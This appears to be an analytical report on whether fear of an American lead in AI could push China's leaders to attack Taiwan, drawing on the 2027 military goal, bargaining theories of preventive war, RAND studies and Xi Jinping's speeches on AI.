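# Does China's leadership see a closing window for action on Taiwan as AI advances?

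## The dispute over Taiwan and the 2027 date

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of 23.2 million people off the south-east coast of China. The People's Republic of China (PRC) claims the island but has never controlled it, and its leaders have long said that they will take it, by agreement if possible and by force if necessary. Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips. Some analysts argue that American progress in AI, built on those chips, could leave China permanently weaker, and that Beijing may therefore attack sooner. On this view China faces a closing window, a period in which a state expects to do better by acting now than later. Other analysts answer that Chinese leaders do not see AI this way, that they think time is on their side, or that an attack would not close the gap with the United States in AI.

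### Taiwan's status and Beijing's claim

The Qing Empire took Taiwan in 1683 and ceded it to Japan in 1895 after losing a war. When Japan lost the Second World War, the Republic of China (ROC), which then governed the mainland, took over the island. The Communist Party won the Chinese civil war in 1949 and founded the PRC, and the defeated ROC government retreated to Taiwan, where it remains. The ruling party, the Kuomintang (KMT), kept the island under martial law until 1987. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, Taiwanese voters first elected their president directly in 1996, and since 2000 the office has alternated between the KMT and the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP). The KMT wants lower tension with Beijing and is open to eventual unification with a democratic mainland. President Lai Ching-te of the DPP, in office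 since May 2024, asserts that Taiwan is already a sovereign country.

Beijing treats Taiwan's status as an unresolved matter from the civil war. The National People's Congress' *Anti-Secession Law* (2005) commits the state to do its utmost for peaceful unification and offers Taiwan a high degree of autonomy afterwards. Article 8 sets three conditions under which the state "shall employ non-peaceful means": if separatists bring about Taiwan's secession in fact, if "major incidents" occur that would lead to secession, or if the possibilities for peaceful reunification are "completely exhausted". The law contains no deadline and no reference to the balance of power. But only China's leaders judge whether the last condition has been met, so they could use it to legally justify an attack they wanted for another reason, such as fear of falling behind in technology.

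Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, has kept the policy of seeking peaceful unification without ruling out force. At the Communist Party's 2022 congress, he promised to strive for peaceful reunification "with the greatest sincerity" and added that China "will never promise to renounce the use of force", the state news agency Xinhua (2022) reported. Chinese officials also tie unification to "national rejuvenation", which they aim to complete by 2049, the centenary of the PRC.

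### What the United States has promised

The United States recognised the ROC as the government of China until 1 January 1979, when it switched recognition to the PRC and moved to end its defence treaty with Taiwan. In the joint communiqué announcing the change, it "acknowledges the Chinese position" that Taiwan is part of China, but does not state agreement with it. Congress then passed the Taiwan Relations Act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 22*. The act makes it American policy to supply Taiwan with defensive arms and to keep the capacity to resist force or coercion against the island. It treats any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by non-peaceful means as a matter of "grave concern", expressly including boycotts and embargoes, so it would cover a blockade as well as a landing.

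The Taiwan Relations Act does not oblige the United States to defend Taiwan. Officials and scholars call this strategic ambiguity, and the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2025) describes the debate over it. Supporters say the uncertainty restrains both Beijing and Taipei, because neither can be sure whether the United States would intervene. They say it also gives Taipei a reason to spend on its own defence. Critics think the United States should warn China more plainly now that China is stronger.

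Joe Biden said several times that the United States would defend Taiwan, but Donald Trump, in Beijing for a summit with Xi in May 2026, told Fox News that he was not looking to "travel 9,500 miles to fight a war". His administration had announced an $11 billion arms package for Taiwan in December 2025, the largest ever, but in the same interview he said he was holding a further $14 billion "in abeyance" and called it "a very good negotiating chip". Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress in June that American policy had not changed. The second package had still not gone ahead by autumn. *Taiwan Arms Sale Backlog, October 2026 Update* (O'Connor, Brown and Bell, 2026) reports that Congress received no new notices of sales to Taiwan in October, although the first two fighters from an older $8 billion order arrived.

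Chinese officials describe Taiwan as a "pawn" that Washington uses to "contain" China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan Defense and Military Issues* (2026). That suspicion predates the AI race and would affect how Beijing interprets an American lead in any technology.

### Where the 2027 date comes from

At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 9 March 2021, Senator Dan Sullivan asked Admiral Philip Davidson, then head of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, how China's recent conduct affected his timeline for a conflict over Taiwan. According to the transcript, Davidson replied that he worried about Beijing bringing forward its ambition to supplant American leadership by 2050. He said Taiwan was one of Beijing's ambitions before then, and that the threat was "manifest during this decade, in fact, in the next six years". He did not name 2027 in that answer,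 but listeners arrived at the date by adding six years to 2021.

Minutes earlier in the same hearing, Davidson had backed full funding for a $4.6 billion programme to strengthen American forces in the region. Beijing promptly accused him of trying to "hype up" the threat to inflate the defence budget, according to the Taipei Times (2021). The phrase "Davidson window" still became popular in Washington. A congressional aide quoted in Defense News' *How DC became obsessed with a potential 2027 Chinese invasion of Taiwan* (2024) drew "a direct line" from the testimony to new American military financing for Taiwan.

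In October 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee set a "centennial military building goal" for 2027, a hundred years after the founding of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the party's armed forces. Several newspapers and politicians took this to mean that China had moved its deadline for a fully modern military from 2035 to 2027. Hart, Glaser and Funaiole (2021), in *China’s 2027 Goal Marks the PLA’s Centennial, Not an Expedited Military Modernization*, checked the claim against Chinese documents and rejected it. Chinese planners like three-step schedules, and the old first step expired in 2020, so the party needed a new near-term goal. It kept the later goals of "basically" completing modernisation by 2035 and having a "world-class" military by mid-century.

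General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, later told Congress that Davidson had drawn on a speech in which Xi called on the PLA to develop the capability to seize Taiwan by 2027 instead of 2035. Radio Free Asia's *CIA director* (2023) reports that William Burns, then director of the Central Intelligence Agency, said in February 2023 that the United States knew "as a matter of intelligence" that Xi had ordered the PLA to be ready to invade by 2027. Washington has never released the text of the speech, and Beijing has never confirmed the order. Davidson's sources are also disputed, and a Taiwanese analyst quoted in the Taipei Times (2025) thinks he was extrapolating from Xi's public modernisation goals.

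These accounts can both be true. Hart and colleagues worked from published texts, which would not reveal a private instruction, and they wrote before Milley and Burns spoke. Some later evidence ties the public goal to Taiwan. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Three Pillars Underpinning the 2027 Centennial Military Building Goal* describes a 2023 article by He Lei, a lieutenant general and vice president of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. The article lists national unification among the missions for which the PLA must meet the 2027 goal. It drew notice because Chinese sources seldom link the goal to Taiwan. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China, whose preface Small Wars Journal reprinted, states the link most strongly, saying that by 2027 the PLA must be able to win a "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan. A readiness goal for Taiwan probably exists, but American officials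 are the only source for its exact content.

### Why readiness is not a decision

Burns added that the order did not mean Xi had decided to invade in 2027 or any other year. According to an American official, Xi complained at a summit near San Francisco in November 2023 about American reports of plans for military action in 2027 or 2035, and said "There are no such plans". Even if true, this would not contradict the order Burns described, because a leader can order his forces to be able to attack without having a plan to do so.

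Governments routinely prepare for wars that they hope to avoid. General Ronald Clark, who commands the US Army in the Pacific and helped prepare Davidson's testimony as Davidson's chief of staff, said in October 2026 that his forces still work towards 2027. He meant it as a deadline for preparedness, not a forecast, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026). Setting a date is a good way to speed up a slow bureaucracy. A strong PLA could also serve Beijing without a war, by frightening Taiwan's leaders into negotiating.

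Readiness still matters because a leader who already has an invasion force can act on a change of mind. Such a force takes years to build, but "intent is something that can change quickly," as Milley told Congress. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) judged in March that Chinese leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timeline. It expects them to weigh the PLA's readiness, Taiwan's politics and the chance of American intervention.

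An order to be ready by 2027 shows that Xi wants the option by then, but not that he expects it to get worse afterwards. The PLA plans to keep improving its forces until mid-century, which on its face is a reason to wait. The argument for a closing window therefore depends on China's rivals improving faster than China does. The Jamestown Foundation suggests that Chinese strategists may see an opportunity in the late 2020s, before new technologies and shifting alliances move the military balance against them. However, it relies on books by American authors for this, rather than on Chinese military texts.

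### The calendar for 2027 and 2028

Four dates recur in this report. The PLA's centenary falls on 1 August 2027. Later that year, the Communist Party holds its 21st congress, where Xi will either step down or begin an unprecedented fourth term. Taiwan elects a president and a legislature in January 2028, and Americans choose Trump's successor that November.

The Taiwanese vote may matter most. American officials told Reuters that some Chinese officials hope it will produce a government more open to unification (*US officials deem Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely before 2028, sources say*, carried by The Jerusalem Post). A fourth DPP victory in a row would disappoint them and could make it easier for Beijing to invoke the "completely exhausted" condition in Article 8. Reuters's sources disagreed about the American election. Three thought Beijing would want to see the result before deciding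 anything, partly because American voters have become less supportive of military action abroad, while one said Beijing regards the two American parties as largely aligned on Taiwan.

### AGI, chips and export controls

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. Researchers have no agreed test for it, and people who forecast its arrival often have different systems in mind. AI that can do the work of AI researchers could speed up the building of its own successors. A modest lead might then grow, whereas normally rivals would copy the leader and catch up. Some strategists worry that this could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on its rivals, including those with nuclear weapons. No one knows whether AI can deliver such a lead, but believing that it might would be enough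 to make Chinese leaders feel hurried over Taiwan.

Advanced AI requires compute, the computing power used to train and run models. To train a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, a company links tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and runs them for weeks or months. Serving the model to users takes more chips. American firms such as Nvidia design most of these chips, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them in factories called fabs, and its most advanced fabs are in Taiwan. The American lead in AI therefore depends on factories within easy range of Chinese missiles, since the Taiwan Strait is roughly 70 nautical miles (130 kilometres) wide at its narrowest. Some people hope that the world's dependence on these fabs deters an attack, an idea known as the silicon shield.

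Export controls are American and allied rules that limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Washington introduced the core of the present system in October 2022 and has repeatedly tightened and loosened it since. A foreign fab that uses American technology may need an American licence, so TSMC cannot freely make the best AI chips for Chinese customers. The Netherlands and Japan, home to important toolmakers, also restrict some sales. As a result, American companies can buy from Taiwan's best fabs on terms that their Chinese rivals cannot get. Beijing has so far responded partly by pushing to make more at home, and ODNI says it is speeding up efforts to depend less on the United States for semiconductors and AI.

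### Four claims in one

The argument that AI is closing China's window on Taiwan usually combines four claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

- A window is in fact closing. China would really do worse by waiting. Testing this takes measurements of American and Chinese AI, of chip supply and of military power, along with some account of what AI changes in a war.
- Chinese leaders believe that it is closing. No measurement of American models can establish this. The evidence has to come from what the leaders say, above all to each other, and from what they spend money on.
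- AI is the reason. Leaders might feel hurried by Taiwanese politics, a slowing economy or Xi's age. To credit AI, one would want to find them linking it to the timing of action on Taiwan, or changing their plans after some advance in it.
- They would act on the belief by attacking. A state that expects to fall behind can also build its own chips, smuggle them, bargain, or live with being second. Here the useful evidence is the record of how other states behaved when they feared decline, and what the PLA is visibly preparing to do.

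China's leaders could attack Taiwan because they wrongly believe their window is closing, or they may not notice that it is. The 2027 goal is often cited in this argument, but it is poor evidence that AI is the reason for any haste. The party announced it in October 2020, two years before the main chip controls and before ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention. The PLA already wanted AI for its weapons and command systems, and the published goal mentions it. Fear of an American AGI is a much less likely motive for choosing 2027, which is also the PLA's centenary.

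## How to test a claim that a state will attack before it weakens

A state starts a preventive war to avoid losing relative power in the future. In pre-emption, by contrast, a state strikes because it thinks an enemy is about to attack. If China invaded Taiwan to prevent American dominance in AI, the war would be preventive, because the danger Beijing feared would not be imminent. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. But states often lose power relative to their rivals and usually don't attack in response, so a useful theory has to explain which kinds of decline lead to an attack.

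### Why the two sides cannot make a deal

Most later work builds on *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), an article by the political scientist James Fearon. The article's starting puzzle is why states fight at all, since war destroys things both sides value and there ought to be a settlement both would prefer. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war for it, and the war would do 20 worth of damage to each. Fighting is then worth 30 to each side (half of 100, minus 20). Both would do better with any division that gives each more than 30, such as an even split or 60 to 40.

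They may fight anyway, partly because each side knows things the other does not and has a motive to bluff. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had no good way to correct the Russians, because they would have had no reason to believe a boast and a convincing explanation would have given away the war plan.

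The other reason is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when neither side has any secrets. A state that is gaining power cannot credibly promise not to use that power later. In Fearon's model, a rising state and a declining state bargain over the same prize round after round. In the first round the declining state is still strong, so the rising state would concede a lot to avoid a fight, up to everything at stake in that round. It can also promise to be generous in the next round, but by then it will be stronger, no court will enforce that promise, and it will do best to demand as much as the other side would concede rather than fight. The declining state can foresee this. If it expects to lose a lot of power compared with the damage it would suffer in a war, it does better to attack while its chances are good.

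In Fearon's words, the declining state in this model attacks "because it fears the peace it will have to accept". Chinese leaders could therefore have this motive without expecting an American invasion, if they expected that a United States with far better AI could dictate terms, for instance by recognising Taiwan as a state and daring Beijing to respond. American assurances would do little to ease this fear, even if Beijing thought them sincere, because a later president would inherit that power and could break the promise.

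Fearon does see one way out, which is for the rising state to give away or limit some of the sources of its new strength. European powers once had a similar practice, called compensation by diplomats, in which a state that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals make matching gains. The nearest equivalent in AI would be for Washington to let China buy more of the best chips.

Germany in 1914 is Fearon's main example. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and their Austrian allies feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks the preventive motive made German leaders willing to run a serious risk but did not produce the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fear of decline might similarly make Chinese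 leaders willing to gamble in a Taiwan crisis that began for some other reason, and people who look only for a planned invasion could miss this effect.

### How large and how fast the shift must be

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how much power has to shift before bargaining fails. The general condition compares two amounts. One is the shift in power between one round of bargaining and the next. The other is the bargaining surplus, meaning what would be left of the prize if each side first took what it could get by fighting. War follows when the shift is larger than the surplus. In the simplest case, with states that care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state attacks if

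Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in its rival's chance of winning a war and d is the share of the prize that a war would destroy. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the rival's chance of winning has to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If it destroys a third, the rise has to exceed 50 points. If it destroys half, no shift is large enough, and the declining state should settle however bad its prospects are.

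A slow decline is much less dangerous than a sudden one of the same total size, because Δ is the change from one round to the next. Suppose again that war would destroy a fifth of the prize. A sudden shift of 30 points leads to war, but ten steps of 3 points do not, because the declining state can make a small concession at each step and no single step is worth fighting over.

This makes the pace of AI central to the argument about Taiwan. China has time to copy, catch up or adjust if armies and industries take decades to absorb each advance, but the shift might arrive in a few years or less if AI systems can speed up the building of their successors. Even then, better AI might not change the odds of winning a war by tens of percentage points. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the advantages of getting AGI first are smaller than people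 tend to expect, because armies respond to each other's innovations and decisive victories between great powers are hard to achieve with any technology.

A smaller shift can also provoke an attack if it crosses an important military threshold. Levy, in *Preventive War*, gives nuclear weapons as the clearest case. Israel, for example, struck an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007. AGI fits this pattern poorly because there is no agreed test for it, so Chinese leaders might not know that the United States was about to develop it, or already had.

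Powell also analyses disputes in which the prize is itself a source of power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967. A state that gives up a little territory in such a dispute is weaker in the next round of bargaining, which invites further demands. Fearon had shown that this need not lead to war as long as small concessions have small effects. Powell adds that bargaining can break down where control of one place, such as a mountain pass, abruptly changes the military balance. Taiwan's chip fabs might be a prize of this kind, because the American lead in AI depends on them, though a fab is less likely than a mountain pass to survive a battle.

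He also describes how a state may go to war without a sudden shift in power, because it decides that maintaining its defences indefinitely would cost more than a single attempt to remove the threat. An AI race lasting decades could put China in that position, but this would be a good reason to attack Taiwan only if the attack would end the race.

In most of these models, a state that is getting stronger should wait. Monteiro and Debs (2018) object in *An Economic Theory of War* that Germany and Japan were weak but rising before the Second World War and went to war anyway. China's growth is therefore some reason to expect it to wait, but it could still attack while it is rising.

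### What happens when the shift is hard to see

Monteiro argues in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that large, rapid shifts in power usually come from a decision to build something, such as a nuclear weapon, and rarely from economic growth. That changes the prediction, because the state making the decision can foresee how its rival will react. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, show that peace should hold if the rival can see the investment, because the rival will threaten to attack and the investor will back off. If the investor can hide its work, it may be tempted to finish in secret, before its rival can stop it. The rival knows this and may attack on suspicion alone.

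Debs and Monteiro used the model to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the United States justified by citing weapons programmes that Iraq turned out not to have. In a reply on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, David Lake identified the model's main innovation as the time lag between starting a weapons programme and its effect on the odds of victory. A preventive attack has to happen during that lag.

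America's big data centres are hard to conceal and its companies advertise their new models, but what those models can do is harder to judge, especially before release. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way governments count planes or missiles, and that existing tests of its abilities are often wrong. Beijing could therefore overestimate the American lead as easily as underestimate it. Beijing and Washington could also disagree about who would win a war, as Japan and Russia did in 1904.

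If Beijing would go to war over American AI, and Washington knew it, then on this theory Washington should be holding back the AI investment that Beijing can see. Instead, it is pushing ahead. American officials may have concluded that China would not attack for this reason. But the model also assumes that one decision-maker weighs the investment against the risk of war, whereas private companies make most of the investment in American AI. They invest to make money and have little reason to slow down because of what might happen in the Taiwan Strait. If this explains the lack of American restraint, that lack is not evidence that the danger is small.

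### What RAND found about AGI and preventive attack

The fullest application of this theory to AI comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, do not try to predict whether or when AGI will arrive. They ask what it would do to international stability if rapid progress continued. Clark, in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes the four variables on which they think a preventive attack depends:

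- The expected shift in the balance of power. Pressure to attack is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be quick and the first country to keep its lead.
- How well the available kinds of preventive action would work. A strike that delayed a rival by a few months would seldom be worth a war.
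- What those actions would cost. The worst cost is escalation to a general war that could bring about the very ruin that the attacker wanted to escape.
- How inevitable conflict with the rival seems. This includes the expectation that the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger, as well as the expectation of war.

The last of these adds to Fearon's model, in which the stronger state always raises its demands. Burdette and Demelash allow that leaders may disagree about whether a rival would exploit its strength. A Chinese leader who thinks Washington intends to contain China whatever Beijing does would feel more pressure to act than one who thinks the two countries can get along.

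Burdette and Demelash then analyse three scenarios in which preventive pressure could lead to war. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same two conclusions about preventive "attacks", a broader term that can also cover limited strikes.

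The four variables suggest some reasons for the second conclusion, which may seem odd because the state that is behind has more to fear. A state that already has AGI has seen what the technology can do, so it has direct evidence of the threat. It may also have better weapons, which would make an attack more likely to succeed, with fewer losses. A state that is behind has to risk war with a stronger opponent over something that might never happen.

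RAND's analysis, if right, weakens the argument that China would attack Taiwan to stop an American monopoly on AGI. It treats that as the less likely kind of preventive war and concludes that the United States would be more tempted to attack, once it had AGI and saw China about to catch up. However, no state has yet faced a rival on the verge of AGI, so this judgement rests on theory and can't be checked against similar cases. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also starts from Fearon's theory but argues that there is a significant risk of war before any one state develops superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

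Clark thinks the outcome depends on whether leaders believe in AGI. He sees a dilemma, because it seems irresponsible to leave leaders uninformed about a technology that could transform the world, but those who grasp its importance are more likely to attack. American efforts to rouse the public for a race with China would carry the same risk, since people in Beijing can also read statements like Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote.

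Writing for RAND, Burdette and Demelash recommend making an attack less useful by spreading out and hardening data centres, so that progress towards AGI does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. This is sensible advice for data centres, but the chips inside them come mostly from fabs in Taiwan, which China claims.

### Why Taiwan is an unusual target

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that fear of a rival's AI would lead to preventive war. Superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Destroying a rival's AI programme might also be impossible. Bombing data centres might succeed where cyberattacks failed, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless.

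They note, however, that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and that a government might do so again if it thought a rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself at a runaway pace.

Their doubt about belief applies fully to Taiwan, since a leader who regards AGI as science fiction will not invade Taiwan to prevent it. Their other doubts apply less well, because an attack on Taiwan would not be an attack on the American AI programme. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons and no treaty that obliges the United States to defend it. Beijing also has its own reasons for wanting the island, so slowing American AI would not have to justify the whole war. Fabs are also harder to replace than data centres. On the other hand, an invasion would be a far larger undertaking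 than a missile strike or a cyberattack, and it would affect American AI only indirectly. In Fearon's and Powell's models, the declining state fights the state it fears. China would instead be fighting Taiwan, which supplies the United States, and whether that would do any good is a separate question.

On Taiwan, Rendall and colleagues claim only that an AI race would add to existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war. Fearon's reading of 1914 is consistent with this. Such an effect is easier to believe than a plan to invade because of AI, but harder to test, since no one could be sure afterwards how much AI had contributed.

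China would also have less drastic options. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with sabotage, and they hope the prospect of sabotage will deter such bids as nuclear retaliation deters nuclear attack. Whether or not such deterrence would be stable, a government that can sabotage a rival's training run has less need to invade Taiwan. China could also steal models or build its own chips.

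RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a separate study of how states might respond to losing the race, suggests that uncertainty about AGI could put especially strong pressure on leaders to act preventively, because they can imagine the worst. The uncertainty could also discourage them from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

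### A worked example

Some arithmetic helps to show how these considerations combine. The numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Let V be the value to Beijing of taking Taiwan, which is 100, and let C be the cost of the war, which is 60. Let q be the chance that an attack succeeds, either now or later. L is the loss that Beijing expects from an American lead in AI, and r is the share of that loss that attacking now would avert. Beijing should attack now only if

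q(now)V − C + rL > the larger of 0 and q(later)V − C

The left side is the value of attacking now. The right side is the value of the better alternative, either never attacking (worth 0) or attacking later. The formula includes only the part of L that attacking now would avert, because Beijing would suffer the rest whatever it did. It leaves out discounting (valuing future gains less than present ones) and assumes that a later attack would avert none of L.

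Suppose first that Beijing is not worried about American AI, so L is 0, and that an attack now has a 0.5 chance of success. The attack is worth 50 − 60 = −10, so Beijing does not attack, even if q(later) is 0 and this is its last chance. A closing window is therefore not enough to make Beijing attack, because acting now may be much better than acting later and still be worse than never acting.

If q(now) rises to 0.7 and L stays at 0, an attack now is worth 70 − 60 = 10, so Beijing would rather attack now than never. If Beijing expects q(later) to be 0.8, an attack later is worth 20, so it waits. If it expects q(later) to be 0.65, an attack later is worth only 5, so it attacks now. This is the ordinary closing window, in which a fairly small change in the forecast makes Beijing attack instead of wait. AI could create such a window by changing the military odds, but so could new American missiles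 or a stronger Taiwanese army.

In the third case Beijing does fear American AI. Let q(now) be 0.5, q(later) 0.4 and L 40. Attacking now is worth −10 + 40r, and the best alternative, never attacking, is worth 0. Beijing therefore attacks only if r is above 0.25, meaning that war now would avert more than a quarter of the loss. The fall in the military odds from 0.5 to 0.4 makes no difference, because Beijing would not attack later at either figure. The decision depends on whether attacking Taiwan would do enough to stop the United States from pulling ahead.

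That threshold depends heavily on how bad Beijing expects the loss to be, which is why arguments about Taiwan so often become arguments about AGI. If L were 400 instead of 40, r would only have to exceed 0.025. A leader who expects an American AGI to end the Communist Party's rule might therefore accept a war with poor odds and little effect on American AI, but would not if he expected only modest improvements in AI.

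But r could also be negative. A war might cut China off from foreign chips and drive the United States into an all-out effort to build AGI, which would leave Beijing further behind than if it had done nothing. In the earlier case where Beijing attacked, q(now) was 0.7 and q(later) was 0.65. If we add a loss L of 40 and set r at −0.2, an attack now is worth 10 − 8 = 2, less than the 5 from attacking later, so Beijing waits.

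The formula also leaves out peaceful ways to reduce L. Suppose that in the third case China could avert half of L, at a cost of 5, by building its own chips and stealing American models, but that a war would end these efforts. Peace is then worth 20 − 5 = 15 instead of 0, and Beijing attacks only if r is above 0.625. Evidence that China can catch up peacefully therefore counts against the claim that it will attack.

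All these quantities are Beijing's own estimates, which may be wrong. Outsiders can measure some of the underlying conditions, and the table lists the sections that cover them.

| Quantity | Evidence that bears on it | Section |
|---|---|---|
| q(now) | Whether the PLA could land on Taiwan or blockade it today | Checking readiness and reading the warning signs |
| q(later) | What AI would do for the forces on each side | Judging what AI would change in a war over Taiwan |
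| L | What Chinese leaders expect from American AI, and how far ahead it is | Finding out what Chinese leaders believe about advanced AI; Measuring the American lead in AI |
| r | How an attack would affect each country's supply of chips | Working out what an attack would do to the supply of AI chips |
| V and C | Politics in Taiwan and China, the economy, and China's past uses of force | Weighing the other reasons for haste or patience |

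Fearon also argued in 2025 that even a very advanced AI would struggle to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons. If Chinese leaders agree, L is smaller, because a state that can still retaliate is hard to coerce.

American policy can change several of these quantities at once, sometimes in opposite directions. Tighter export controls may raise L by holding back Chinese AI. They may also lower C, since China would lose less if fabs it is not allowed to use were destroyed. New fabs in the United States would lower r, because American companies would keep some of their supply after an attack. The section on American policies covers these trade-offs.

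## Finding out what Chinese leaders believe about advanced AI

The loss Beijing expects from an American lead in AI (L in the worked example) depends on what a few dozen people there believe. They deliberate in secret, so outsiders have to infer their beliefs from official texts, many of them repetitive, and from government spending.

### Which Chinese texts carry authority

Xi's own words are the most important source. He heads the party, the state and the armed forces, and officials have to study what he says and show that they are acting on it. The next most important sources are plans and policies from the central authorities, such as the five-year plans and the documents of the State Council, China's cabinet.

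Much of what Xi has said about AI comes from "collective study sessions" of the Politburo, the party's two dozen or so most senior leaders. A translator's note to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) describes them as afternoons, held roughly every six weeks, when an outside expert lectures on one policy issue and Xi then gives a speech. The choice of topic can itself show what the leadership considers important, according to *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), a translation by the American think tank CSIS.

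The public sees only edited versions of these speeches. State media first issue a summary, called a readout. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* (2018), from a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, warns that the English readout often has much less detail than the Chinese one. Months later, the party journal *Qiushi* may print all or part of the speech. *Xi Jinping's Speech to the Politburo Study Session on the Digital Economy* (2022) is an example. Xi gave the speech in October 2021, and the following January *Qiushi* published what it called the "main part", so outsiders do not know what the editors left out.

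Other Chinese texts are weaker evidence of what leaders think. Commentaries in state media show how propaganda officials want people to understand Xi's words. Provincial programmes show what local officials think will please Beijing or attract its money. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty, but he was speaking for a company that sells AI. Scholars do not speak for the party, but some advise officials, and their essays show which arguments are circulating near the leadership.

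Chinese leaders' silence is harder to interpret than their statements, and how much we can infer from it depends on the question. If Xi wanted the whole country to race for AGI, he would have to tell ministries, provinces and companies, and some of that would get into print. But if he feared that American AI was closing his window for action on Taiwan, he would need to tell only a few people and would have good reason to hide it from Washington.

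Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an analyst sees a 50% chance that AGI is a top national priority, and thinks Xi's published speeches would mention AGI with 70% probability if it were and 10% if it were not. Finding no mention should lower the 50% to 25%. Suppose the analyst also sees a 20% chance that Xi privately fears a closing window, and thinks there is only a 10% chance he would reveal that fear in a published speech if he had it. Finding no mention of it should lower the 20% only to about 18%.

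### What Xi has said about AI

The Politburo held its first study session on AI in October 2018. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* translates the main phrases from the readout, in which Xi called AI "a key strategic lever" for gaining the initiative in global technological competition and urged scientists to explore the field's "uncharted zones". *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, a later Chinese article, quotes him as saying that faster progress in AI would determine whether China could seize the opportunities of a new technological revolution. Bishop (2018), who writes the newsletter Sinocism, concluded at the time that the party expected the winner in AI to have "massive economic, social and military advantages".

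The Politburo did not return to AI in a study session until 25 April 2025, after dozens of sessions on other subjects. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came surprisingly close to the best American ones. Xi told the Politburo that China must "face disparities head-on", master high-end chips and basic software, and "win superiority" in AI. Xinhua headlined its readout with a call for officials to be "strongly oriented toward applications". Xi also spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI noted in DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI* that Chinese leaders had never before called the risks of AI unprecedented.

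On 20 January 2026 Xi addressed provincial and ministerial leaders at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. His address is often called the "epoch-making" speech because the South China Morning Post reported that he called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and compared it with the industrial revolution. *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) repeats that report. The phrase does not appear in the text of the speech that *Qiushi* published in April, *在省部级主要领导干部学习贯彻党的二十届四中全会精神专题研讨班上的讲话* (2026).

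He may still have said it, because the published versions of this speech also differ elsewhere. He told the officials to watch for new changes in the key factors that shape China's situation. CCTV's same-day broadcast, *Xi Jinping Delivered an Important Speech at the Opening Ceremony* (2026), gives the international situation and the technological revolution as examples. The *Qiushi* text gives a technological revolution led by AI and the shrinking and ageing of China's population. Xi evidently thinks AI is important enough to mention alongside demographic decline, but he does not describe it in either version as a contest that one country is about to win.

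Xi then told officials to stay steady and confident in strategy, and not to rush into new industries all at once or throw away the strengths of the old ones. Elsewhere in the speech, he told them to stand up to "external suppression and containment" (外部打压遏制). That passage does not mention AI, but it suggests that he already sees the United States as hostile, a view that, according to RAND, adds to the pressure to act.

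Ten days later the Politburo studied "future industries". In his published speech, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (2026), Xi says China is level or leading in more and more of these fields but still has many weaknesses. He wants "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) to break foreign chokeholds on key technologies. Otherwise he recommends doing the easier things first and not wasting money on fashionable projects. He names six priorities: quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, sixth-generation mobile networks, and "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines. AGI is not on the list. Xi also tells officials not to govern new technology like the blind men in the fable, who each feel only one part of an elephant.

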